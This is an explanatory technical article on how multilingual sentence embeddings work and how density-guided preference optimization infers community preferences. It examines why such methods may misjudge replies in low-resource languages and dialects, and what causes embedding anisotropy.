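# Multilingual Embedding Distortions and the Alignment of Language Models to Low-Resource Language Communities

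## Sentence embeddings, communities and alignment

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Search engines and chatbots that look up documents rely on embeddings because comparing two lists of numbers takes far less computation than having a large model read both texts. More recently, researchers have also used embeddings to align language models, which means training them to behave as people want. Alignment normally takes thousands of human judgments about which of two answers is better. Representation-based alignment instead infers a community's preferences from the positions of texts in an embedding space, using replies that the community kept, answered or endorsed to identify the regions where a good reply should fall.

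For this to work, distances in the embedding space have to reflect what people mean and what they find acceptable. Encoders learn these distances from training text, and far more of that text is in English than in most other languages.

### How a sentence becomes a vector

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2026) describes an open encoder from Google that processes text in the usual steps. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several, so "unhelpfulness" might become "un", "help", "ful" and "ness". A lookup table gives each token a starting vector of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through the 24 layers of a transformer, a type of neural network. Each layer updates every vector with information from all the others, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Pooling then merges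 the token vectors into one, which EmbeddingGemma 2 does by simple averaging. Finally, the model converts the average into a vector of 768 numbers and rescales it to length 1.

Some encoders pool differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding appends an end marker to the text and keeps only the last layer's vector at that marker (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). Information in the network flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end marker can draw on the whole text.

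### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance $\|a-b\|$. Multiplying out its square gives

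$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b .$$

For vectors of length 1 the first two terms are both 1 and the dot product is the cosine, so

$$\|a-b\|^2=2\,(1-\cos(a,b)).$$

On unit-length embeddings, then, the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order.

Suppose an encoder with three dimensions gives "Thanks, that helped" the vector $a=(1,0,0)$, "Very useful, thank you" the vector $b=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and "The bus leaves at six" the vector $c=(0,0.6,0.8)$. All three vectors have length 1.

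| Pair | Cosine | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| b and c | 0.36 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| a and c | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The two messages of thanks are closest by both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. The two measures can disagree when vectors differ in length. Doubling $b$ to $(1.6,1.2,0)$ leaves its cosine similarity with $a$ at 0.80 but increases the distance between them from 0.63 to 1.34.

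How the encoder learned to place texts, not the arithmetic, determines whether a similarity of 0.80 is high and whether it represents the same degree of likeness in two different languages.

### Contrastive training

Most current encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together. For a text $q$ with a partner $p^+$ and a set of unrelated texts $p^-$, the contrastive loss is, in its simplest form,

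$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{\cos(q,p^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Training adjusts the encoder to make this number small, and it gets small when the partner is closer to $q$ than the unrelated texts are. With the vectors above and $\tau=0.5$, taking $a$ as the text, $b$ as its partner and $c$ as the unrelated text gives a loss of 0.18. If $c$ were the partner the loss would be 1.78, and training would pull $c$ towards $a$ and push $b$ away.

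Developers don't need to collect most of the unrelated texts separately, because they can use the partners of the other texts in the same training batch. Many also add "hard negatives", which are texts that look relevant but aren't. Schechter Vera and colleagues also penalise high similarity between randomly chosen texts, because embeddings otherwise tend to cluster in a narrow cone.

Whoever collects the training pairs decides which texts "belong together". In *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained the multilingual E5 encoders on about a billion pairs, including headlines with news articles, questions with answers, Reddit comments with responses, and sentences with their translations. The texts in such pairs share a topic far more reliably than they share a tone. An encoder may still pick up politeness, or the manners of a particular forum, but only to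 the extent that these correlate with which texts are paired.

### One encoder for many languages

The first widely used multilingual models learned by filling in blanked-out words in running text, without training on pairs of translated sentences. Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT) trained this way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. It used one vocabulary of word pieces for all of them, with no marker to show which language a text was in and no training objective that moved a sentence's embedding closer to that of its translation.

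Some structure common to the languages emerged anyway. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) averaged mBERT's token vectors to get one vector for each sentence in 5,000 translated pairs. They computed the average shift from an English sentence to its German translation, added that shift to each English vector, and looked for the nearest German one. In all but the bottom layers, this was the correct translation more than half the time. So sentences with the same meaning had corresponding positions in the two languages, but those positions were some distance apart because they also depended partly on the language.

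Facebook AI trained XLM-R with the same recipe on far more text, over two terabytes of web pages in 100 languages. Its shared vocabulary has 250,002 tokens, which the developers derived from a billion lines of sampled text, according to *XLM-V* (2023). A language that supplies few of those lines gets few tokens of its own, so its words break into more fragments. The corpus was very uneven. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) list 300.8 GiB of English, 0.3 GiB of Hausa and 0.1 GiB of Oromo. They say a model of this kind usually needs at least a few hundred MiB to learn a language, which puts Hausa roughly at that minimum and Oromo below it.

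Conneau and colleagues reduced the imbalance by changing how they sampled. They drew from a language with $n$ sentences in proportion to $n^{0.3}$ instead of $n$. English has about 1,000 times as many tokens as Hausa in their corpus. If sentences follow the same ratio, English appeared only about 8 times as often in training. Sampling adds no new Hausa text, so each Hausa sentence was then repeated about 125 times as often as each English one.

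Adding languages to a model without making it larger eventually lowers its accuracy. Low-resource languages benefit at first from related ones, but as more languages are added, they all have to share the same limited capacity. In Conneau and colleagues' tests, average accuracy on a sentence-inference task fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A larger model recovers some of the loss.

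Later encoders start from such models and add training on paired data. Wang and colleagues started their two larger multilingual E5 encoders from XLM-R and used a billion pairs, 160 million of which were translations. Training on translations directly pulls together the embeddings of a sentence and its counterpart in another language. Where pairs are scarce, developers create synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million for Qwen3-Embedding, and Google used its Gemini models to generate many of the training sets for *Gemini Embedding* (2025). In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), Uemura, Zhang and Adelani machine-translated English sentence pairs into nine African languages and discarded those whose estimated translation quality was too low. The encoders they compared with their own included BGE-M3, another open multilingual model about the same size as the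 largest multilingual E5. Synthetic pairs fill gaps, but sentences that began as English are unlikely to reflect a community's own way of writing.

The 2026 releases claim broader coverage. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), released in February, is meant for more than 119 languages. Google released Gemini Embedding 2 in March, and Choi and Duerig (2026) report in the announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2*, that it covers over 100. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), from the same month, covers speech as well as text. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) report an average of 69.9 on a large multilingual benchmark, compared with 68.4 for the first Gemini Embedding. EmbeddingGemma 2, which also handles images and sound, improved only slightly on the same benchmark, from 61.15 for its predecessor to 61.36. These averages cover many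 languages and tasks, so a model can do badly in one language with little effect on its average.

Several of the new encoders also get part of their geometry from older or larger ones. Early in training EmbeddingGemma 2, Schechter Vera and colleagues mainly minimised the distance between its vectors and Gemini Embedding 2's vectors for the same texts. Jina AI did something similar with Qwen3-Embedding. If the larger encoder misplaces texts in some language, the smaller one probably starts out with the same mistake, though later contrastive training may change it.

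### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

The standard raw material of alignment is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$ to some prompt, and $p_0(y)$ the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The difference $s(y)=\log p(y)-\log p_0(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

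$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move away from the copy. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the model began. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

That weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but DPO cannot distinguish a correct label from a reversed one. Once a model has learned the right ordering from other examples, DPO treats a reversed pair as a large error and pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. Anyone who replaces human labels with a cheaper substitute therefore needs to know how often the substitute gets the order wrong, and for which communities.

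### Communities without labels

Most online communities have no preference pairs and no prospect of getting them. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, explain that informal groups lack the money and organisation for labelling, and that outsiders who label on a group's behalf may misread its customs. In some groups, asking for labels can itself do harm. For eating disorder support forums, one of their cases, they cite problems of consent and the risk of re-traumatising members.

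These groups do have a record of their own conversations. Gerard and Volkova collected about 9.2 million Reddit posts on eating disorder support and 8.3 million posts from Russian-language communities that document a conflict, all with traces of how members responded, such as upvotes, likes and replies. Their method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), uses an encoder to turn accepted replies into preference pairs for DPO. It is appealing because it uses existing data, needs no labeling and can use an off-the-shelf encoder. Gerard and Volkova caution that acceptance is not consent, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part.

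Languages that lack labels often lack text too. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, but the XLM-R corpus contains about ten times as much text in Icelandic, which has well under half a million speakers.

Communities also write in ways that a list of languages doesn't capture. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one message or conversation. For example, the title of the 2007 Hindi film *Jab We Met* is the Hindi word for "when" followed by two English words. The title is written in Latin letters, like much informal Hindi, but mBERT's Hindi training data was in Devanagari, the language's standard script.

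A dialect is a form of a language that belongs to a region or a social group and has its own words, grammar or pronunciation. Portuguese speakers call a bus an *autocarro* in Lisbon and an *ônibus* in São Paulo. A language can have plenty of training text while one of its dialects has almost none. Conneau and colleagues' inventory lists 49.1 GiB of Portuguese without separating European from Brazilian text.

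In a forum where members write some messages in Hausa, some in English and many in a mixture, representation-based alignment needs welcome replies to lie close together and unwelcome ones to lie further off, whichever language they are in. But the encoder learned its distances from a collection that may contain a thousand times as much English as Hausa, so a given distance may not mean the same thing in this forum as in one where everybody writes standard English.

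## Learning a community's preferences from the density of accepted replies

DGRO relies on the way forum members filter replies. They answer and upvote some and ignore or delete others, so the replies that remain under similar posts come to resemble one another. If an encoder captures that resemblance, accepted replies will cluster in the embedding space. Gerard and Volkova score a candidate reply by how closely accepted replies surround it, a quantity they call acceptance density.

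### From accepted replies to preference pairs

DGRO needs a store of past messages, or contexts, each with an accepted reply. An encoder turns every context and every reply into a vector. For a new context $h$, DGRO uses only the context vectors to find the $k=150$ nearest stored contexts, then takes their accepted replies as the reference set $B(h)$.

The next step compares replies with replies. If $x$ is the embedding of a candidate reply and $x_j$ the embedding of a reply in the reference set, the candidate's density is the average of a kernel function over the set:

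$$p(x\mid h)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|B(h)|}\sum_{j\in B(h)}K_\sigma(x,x_j),\qquad K_\sigma(x,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$K_\sigma$ is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It equals 1 when two replies have the same embedding and falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. Gerard and Volkova set $\sigma$ by the median heuristic, which normally uses the median distance between pairs of points in the data.

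In this example, the reference set contains three accepted replies with embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The distances between them are 0.63, 0.89 and 0.28, so the median distance is $\sigma=0.63$ and $2\sigma^2=0.8$. Candidate A lies among the accepted replies, and candidate B lies off to one side.

| Candidate | Embedding | Squared distances | Kernel values | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
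| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08, 0.13, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.61 | 0.79 |
| B | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.80, 2.00, 2.56 | 0.37, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.16 |

Candidate A has a higher density than candidate B, so A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one in a DPO training pair. In communities without labels, the candidates are texts generated during training. DPO receives only the order of the two densities, so densities of 0.79 and 0.16 produce the same label as densities of 0.31 and 0.30.

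### The test on English subreddits

Gerard and Volkova tested whether density tracks what people prefer in communities where the preferences were already known. They used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains pairs of replies to the same Reddit post along with the votes each reply received. For every test pair in seven subreddits, they checked whether the reply that voters preferred also had the higher density.

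They compared this local density with a global version that scores every candidate against the same 1,000 random replies, whatever the post. The upper reference point was a reward model trained on human preference labels. The table's agreement column gives the rank correlation between how decisively members voted and how often local density picked the winner. The last column gives the number of training pairs local density needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

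| Subreddit | Global density | Local density | Reward model | Link with agreement | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% | 0.81 | 50 |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% | 0.75 | 150 |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% | 0.75 | 250 |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% | 0.45 | 1,450 |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% | 0.60 | 250 |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% | 0.26 | 250 |
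| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% | 0.90 | 850 |

Averaged over the seven subreddits, local density scores 64% and the reward model 72%, while guessing would score 50%. Density therefore recovers nearly two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing without any labels, which is a respectable result for an off-the-shelf encoder. The gap between density and the reward model ranges from 2 points in r/askhistorians to 16 in r/asksocialscience, though both of those test sets have fewer than 200 pairs.

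Density predicts preferences better where members agree more. The correlation is 0.48 across all communities combined and is statistically significant in four of the seven individually. Gerard and Volkova argue that this rules out a fixed bias in the estimator, because such a bias would not depend on how strongly people agreed. But a fixed bias could also produce this correlation. If density were simply higher for replies that stay on topic, and voters liked those replies too, density would predict lopsided votes better than close ones, because close votes are hard to predict from any single cue.

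The reference pool in this test held every reply in the training split, including those that lost the vote. The density score therefore measured how typical a reply was of all replies to similar posts, whether or not members had liked them. Typical replies won more often, but the experiment did not test a pool of only accepted replies, which is what DGRO is meant to use.

Gerard and Volkova then trained language models with DPO on the density-derived pairs and report that the models recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy of models trained on real labels. Switching among five language models changed the result by less than a percentage point. Still, the density signal puts 28% to 43% of pairs in the wrong order.

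Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, measured how errors on that scale affect DPO. Their automatic labels came from a different method but were about as accurate, 57% to 62% on a standard set of English preference pairs. A small model trained on 50,000 of these labels won 17% of comparisons against one trained on the original human labels and lost 63%. Label smoothing, a change to the DPO loss that allows for some labels being wrong, reduced the share of comparisons it lost to 33%. Gerard and Volkova describe using the standard DPO objective, which doesn't include label smoothing.

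### The Russian-language test

DGRO's only test outside English used the Russian-language conflict posts, which came from VKontakte (VK), a network similar to Facebook. There were no preference labels, so Gerard and Volkova judged the models by their output. All the models started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They compared DGRO with the base model, the base model with examples of community posts in its prompt, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the community's posts.

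Three commercial language models each judged every comparison three times, with the replies in random order. They judged relevance and authenticity (how well a reply matched the community's tone and style). The table gives the share of comparisons that DGRO won, alongside its results for the eating disorder support communities.

| Community | Against base model | Against examples in prompt | Against supervised fine-tuning |
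|---|---|---|---|
| VK (Russian) | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |
| Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |

Gerard and Volkova also had three domain experts assess 50 of the VK examples. The experts agreed with one another moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rank correlation between their judgments and the language models' was 0.55, and the models' judgments matched the expert majority's 82.0% of the time, the highest rate among the four communities. With only 50 examples, the margin of error for that rate is about 11 points. The experts compared a model's reply with a real member's, which is probably easier than choosing between replies from two similarly trained models.

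The win over the base model is the least informative of the three. Pythia's training text was mostly English, so almost any further training on Russian posts should improve on it. Only the comparison with supervised fine-tuning comes close to isolating the effect of the density-derived pairs, because both models were trained on the same posts. DGRO won that comparison 55.3% of the time, give or take 2 points, which is a small but probably real advantage.

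The gain may not come from the density ranking. DPO can change a model's output even when the preferred reply in each pair is chosen at random, and a comparison with a model trained on such pairs would show how much of the gain this effect explains. Galatolo and Beloucif ran this control on English data. After DPO on automatic labels, their largest model beat its supervised starting point by 71% to 19%, but it beat a copy trained on random labels by only 48% to 43%. Three of their four other models also had a much larger lead over the starting point than over the random-label copy. If VK behaves similarly, much of DGRO's 55.3% could come from DPO training itself.

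Gerard and Volkova write that they estimated density on VK in the same way as in the English tests. Their stated default encoder for those tests is all-mpnet-base-v2, and they name no other encoder for Russian. The model card for Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2* gives its language as English. Of its 1.17 billion training pairs, 726 million come from comments on Reddit, the platform used for the English validation.

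Gerard and Volkova tried two other encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and E5-large-v2 (a different model from multilingual E5), and accuracy changed by at most 2 points. But they ran that comparison on the same seven English subreddits, so it cannot show whether density is robust to the choice of encoder in Russian.

If the English encoder did process the Russian posts, DGRO could have won because of surface features. Even an encoder that understands little Russian may separate a fluent post of normal length from one that is garbled or lapses into English. Ranking candidates on such features would make a small, mostly English model sound more like a VK member, which could help it win because the judges were scoring authenticity. The density scores may also have captured something about the community's norms, but win rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

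A direct check would have been feasible. *The Russian-focused embedders' exploration* (2024) had already provided a Russian-focused encoder and a benchmark of 23 Russian embedding tasks. Asking VK members or experts to pick the better reply in a few hundred pairs, more than the 164 in the r/askhistorians test set, would have shown how often density agreed with them. But Russian has abundant text for training models, so even strong agreement there would leave open whether density works in Hausa or Oromo.

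### What the method assumes about distance

DGRO depends on three assumptions about the encoder and the community:

1. Contexts that lie close together come from similar situations.
2. A given distance means the same thing throughout the pool of replies.
3. High density reflects what members accept, and not merely the form of what they write.

The English results support the assumption about situations. Local density beat global density in every subreddit, by 3 to 16 points, so the contexts the encoder found must have been related in some useful way. But each subreddit has one main language and a fairly narrow subject. In a bilingual forum, a search might rank posts in the same language above posts about the same problem.

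The opposite can also happen because there aren't enough posts. Suppose a forum has stored 5,000 contexts and 100 are in Hausa. At least 50 of the 150 neighbours of a new Hausa message must then be in another language, however good the encoder is. A smaller $k$ would avoid this. Gerard and Volkova found that accuracy changed little over a wide range of $k$, though very small neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates.

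DGRO needs distances to be comparable only within a reference set, because it only ranks candidates for the same context. It doesn't matter if densities are higher under one post than under another. If an encoder halved every distance, the median heuristic would halve the bandwidth too, and no ranking would change. But uneven distortion within one reference set is a problem, for instance when texts in one language are packed more closely than texts in another and a single bandwidth is used for both.

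Extending the earlier example shows the effect. Let the three accepted replies be in English, and add a third dimension that registers only language. Candidate C says the same thing as A but in Hausa, and the encoder places it at $(0.576, 0.168, 0.8)$, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A. Its density is 0.32, compared with 0.79 for A. Candidate D is a less fitting reply in English, at $(0,1,0)$. Its density is 0.35, so DGRO labels it as better than C. DPO would then train the model away from a good reply because it is in Hausa.

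*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports experiments relevant to the assumption that density reflects acceptance. They use data from online deliberation platforms, where participants write their own opinions and vote on or rate other statements. Blair and colleagues tested whether the statement a participant liked more was also closer to that participant's own text in embedding space. With all-mpnet-base-v2, DGRO's default encoder, it was closer in 57.8% of cases, which is in the lower part of DGRO's range on Reddit.

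Blair and colleagues then separated opinion from wording. For each of 875 real opinions, a language model wrote one version that kept the stance but changed the words and another that kept most of the words but reversed the stance. One original opinion was that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The encoder placed the version with the same stance closer to the original in only 8.2% of cases. They conclude that the encoder's apparent success on ordinary data comes almost entirely from wording and style that correlate with opinion.

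This test is hard by design, and it compared single texts (Blair and colleagues), whereas DGRO averages over 150 replies. But averaging won't help if the kernel is barely sensitive to the difference that matters. In an eating disorder forum, "you should skip dinner" and "you shouldn't skip dinner" differ by a few letters. If the accepted replies contain only the second, an encoder that relies on wording will still give the first a high density.

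Even with labels, it is hard to predict from text alone what a community will approve of. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to separate highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones in 15 subreddits. They report AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random upvoted comment above a random ordinary one. A simple classifier using all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings and measures such as politeness and toxicity reached 0.65 when trained on all the communities together and 0.69 when trained on each separately. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 0.74. Unlike in DGRO's task, the comments don't answer the same post, but the results suggest that 64% without labels is not far below what is achievable. They also support the premise that norms differ between communities.

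### Sparse regions, dominant members and harmful norms

The kernel assigns a density to any candidate, even one unlike every reply the community has accepted. Two such candidates both have densities close to zero, but DGRO still labels the one with the higher density as preferred, and DPO treats the pair like any other. With the bandwidth from the example, a reply at a squared distance of 2.8 from every accepted reply has a density of 0.030, and one at 3.2 has a density of 0.018.

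Gerard and Volkova describe a case from an eating disorder support community. A thread discussed pharmacies that mix their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, and the real reply warned that nobody knew where the raw ingredients came from. Of the two generated candidates, one claimed to be from a pharmacist and asked whether there was a shortage, and the other defined the keto diet. Neither answered the post, but the keto definition ranked higher by density. Gerard and Volkova say the ranking is effectively arbitrary when all the candidates lie outside the region of accepted replies.

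One remedy is to discard any pair in which neither candidate reaches a minimum density. This would have removed the keto example, but it would also tend to remove pairs in languages that few members use, because accepted replies in those languages are thinly spread. The model would then learn little about those members' preferences, which is arguably better than learning arbitrary ones.

Other limits come from the community's behaviour and would remain even with a perfect encoder. People who only read, or who have left, contribute nothing to the record of accepted replies, and a way of writing that only a minority uses will have low density even if the community welcomes it. A coordinated group could shift the density by voting together. If a community rewards misinformation or harmful advice, DGRO will reproduce them, because nothing in the training corrects for this.

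For these reasons Gerard and Volkova advise against using DGRO across a whole platform. They recommend it for stable communities with settled norms and enough data to estimate density, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need human supervision. Communities that write in a low-resource language are often small, at least online, so this advice excludes many of the groups that might want the method most.

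### Other ways to infer what a community wants

Community preference tuning predates DGRO. *ComPO* (2024) collected pairs of answers from Reddit, with the preference taken from each subreddit, and trained a model that receives the subreddit's name along with the question. The same two answers can then be ranked in opposite orders for different subreddits. The approach doesn't use distances, but it needs explicit preferences between answers, which a forum without voting doesn't produce.

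*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses posts without any votes. A language model turns each post into a question that the post would answer, and the model in training writes several answers. A reward model then scores these answers using the original post as a reference, and the best and worst become a DPO pair. In one test, this raised a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo to 35.9%, from 26.6% with ordinary prompts and no reference posts. The method replaces the encoder with a reward model that takes both the post and the answer as input, so it could detect a reversed stance that an embedding misses. However, it depends on how well that model handles the community's language, and the web text in the experiments was English.

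Another option is to keep the embeddings but learn which directions in the space matter. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) works out the theory for a single line of opinion, where votes reveal the interval that most people accept, and leaves spaces with more dimensions to later work. In a practical version, Blair and colleagues left the encoder sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 dimensions. Distances after the mapping agreed with participants' preferences 77.6% of the time, up from 65.2%, and identified the right stance in 81.1% of the reworded examples, up from 48.3%. So the original embeddings already contained information about stance, but ordinary distance made poor use of it. About 50 labelled comparisons were enough for the map to outperform an encoder they had retrained on synthetic examples of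 reworded and reversed opinions.

Galatolo and Beloucif get their preference signal from the language model's activations, the numbers its middle layers compute. They run the model over up to 500 labelled pairs of answers and fit a linear classifier, or probe, that uses the activations to separate preferred from rejected answers. The probe then labels 50,000 further pairs for training with DPO or a similar method. With DPO on English data, this worked about as well as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

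Galatolo and Beloucif also tested the probe in other languages. It identified the preferred answer 65% to 69% of the time in seven languages with plenty of training text, including Russian. A Russian preference signal can therefore be recovered from a model's internal representations when some labels are available. For African languages, they had only a simpler task, telling positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy was above 70% in most of these languages and reached 84% in Mozambican Portuguese, but it was 58% to 60% in Amharic, which they attribute to its different writing system.

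## Why embeddings crowd together, and more so in languages with little data

An encoder with hundreds of dimensions can point unrelated texts in very different directions, but most encoders leave much of the space unused. Their embeddings crowd together, so two unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or even 0.99. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy. In an isotropic space, embeddings spread evenly in all directions, and the cosine similarity of two random texts averages about 0.

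Crowding matters to DGRO because if irrelevant replies already lie close to the accepted ones, fitting replies cannot lie much closer. Several studies have found more crowding in languages with less training text, but how much it would disturb a density score depends on the form of crowding.

### Three ways to measure crowding

The most common measure is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. For $n$ embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of length 1, the average over all pairs is

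$$A=\frac{\|\sum_i u_i\|^2-n}{n(n-1)}.$$

The sum is long when the embeddings share a direction and short when they cancel out.

IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses variance instead. It starts from the principal components of the embeddings. These are perpendicular directions, the first of which follows the greatest variation, the second the greatest variation that remains, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of $d$ components, the score works out to

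$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}-1\right).$$

It is 1 when every component has the same variance and 0 when one component has all of it.

A simpler measure is the number of principal components needed to explain most of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) set the threshold at 98% in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*.

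Four unrelated texts with the embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ can show how the measures differ. Adding 3 to every first coordinate moves the group sideways. Dividing every second coordinate of the original group by 10 flattens it.

| Arrangement | Mean cosine | IsoScore | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Moved sideways | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2 |
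| Flattened | −0.33 | 0.02 | 1 |

The mean cosine between four evenly spread vectors is −0.33, and it approaches 0 as the number of vectors grows. Mean cosine measures only the sideways move, while IsoScore and the component count measure only the flattening.

Real models differ just as widely. Holmström and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B, a mostly English language model, and Qwen3-8B, a multilingual one. But explaining 98% of the variance required 3,477 components in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3.

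None of the measures shows what information the directions carry, and directions with very little variance can carry a lot. In the layers of Qwen3 where two directions held 98% of the variance, a classifier given only those two identified a text's language no better than chance. Given all the remaining directions, which held 2% of the variance, it was right 96% to 99% of the time.

### Where the crowding comes from

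The oldest explanation starts with rare tokens. A language model predicts the next token by comparing a vector $h$, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector $e_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the stored vectors by

$$\Delta e_i=\eta\,(y_i-p_i)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$, and the others move away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates push it away, and rare tokens drift off together. This should affect low-resource languages most, because many of their tokens are rare in a shared corpus.

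Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that this account is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the factors $y_i-p_i$ add up to 0. With three tokens, the changes might be $0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$, which move each vector but leave their average unchanged.

Most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens. If Adam tripled the last change in the example, the total would be $-0.4h$ instead of 0, and the whole vocabulary would begin to drift.

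They tested the idea by training pairs of models that differed only in the optimizer. Their modified version of Adam, Coupled Adam, uses one shared running average for all token vectors. In nine combinations of model size and dataset size, standard Adam produced an average vector 63% to 82% as long as a typical token vector. With Coupled Adam, this fell to 3% or less. The correlation between token similarities and human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.16 or less to 0.55 or more, though the models became only slightly better at predicting text, if at all. This controlled comparison makes the optimizer the best-supported cause, at least for a language model's stored token vectors. The experiment didn't cover sentence embeddings, which pass through many more layers and usually through contrastive training.

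This kind of drift gives all the vectors a shared offset, like the sideways move in the example. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk credit Biś and colleagues with discovering in 2021 that token vectors are spread almost evenly around their average, so subtracting the average removes most of the anisotropy. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) report a similar result for sentences in *Two Emojis of Difference*. They embedded 1,202 sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi with five commercial encoders. Mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.149 for an OpenAI encoder to 0.700 for a Mistral encoder, but subtracting each encoder's average embedding brought all five values within 0.0013 of zero. They conclude that these differences between encoders came entirely from the offset.

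Centring almost guarantees that result, though. Once the average embedding is zero, the vectors nearly cancel out in the sum above, and $A$ is close to $-1/(n-1)$ however they are arranged. For 1,202 sentences this is −0.0008, which is also the lowest value they report. Even the flattened group in the example would pass this test, so a mean cosine of zero after centring doesn't show that an encoder uses the rest of its space evenly.

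In some models, a single dimension accounts for most of the crowding. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found that random sentence pairs in a middle layer of XLM-R had a mean cosine similarity of 0.92, and that one dimension out of 768 contributed 0.77 of it. Setting that dimension to zero raised the share of sentences that XLM-R matched with their translations only from 50.4% to 53.0%.

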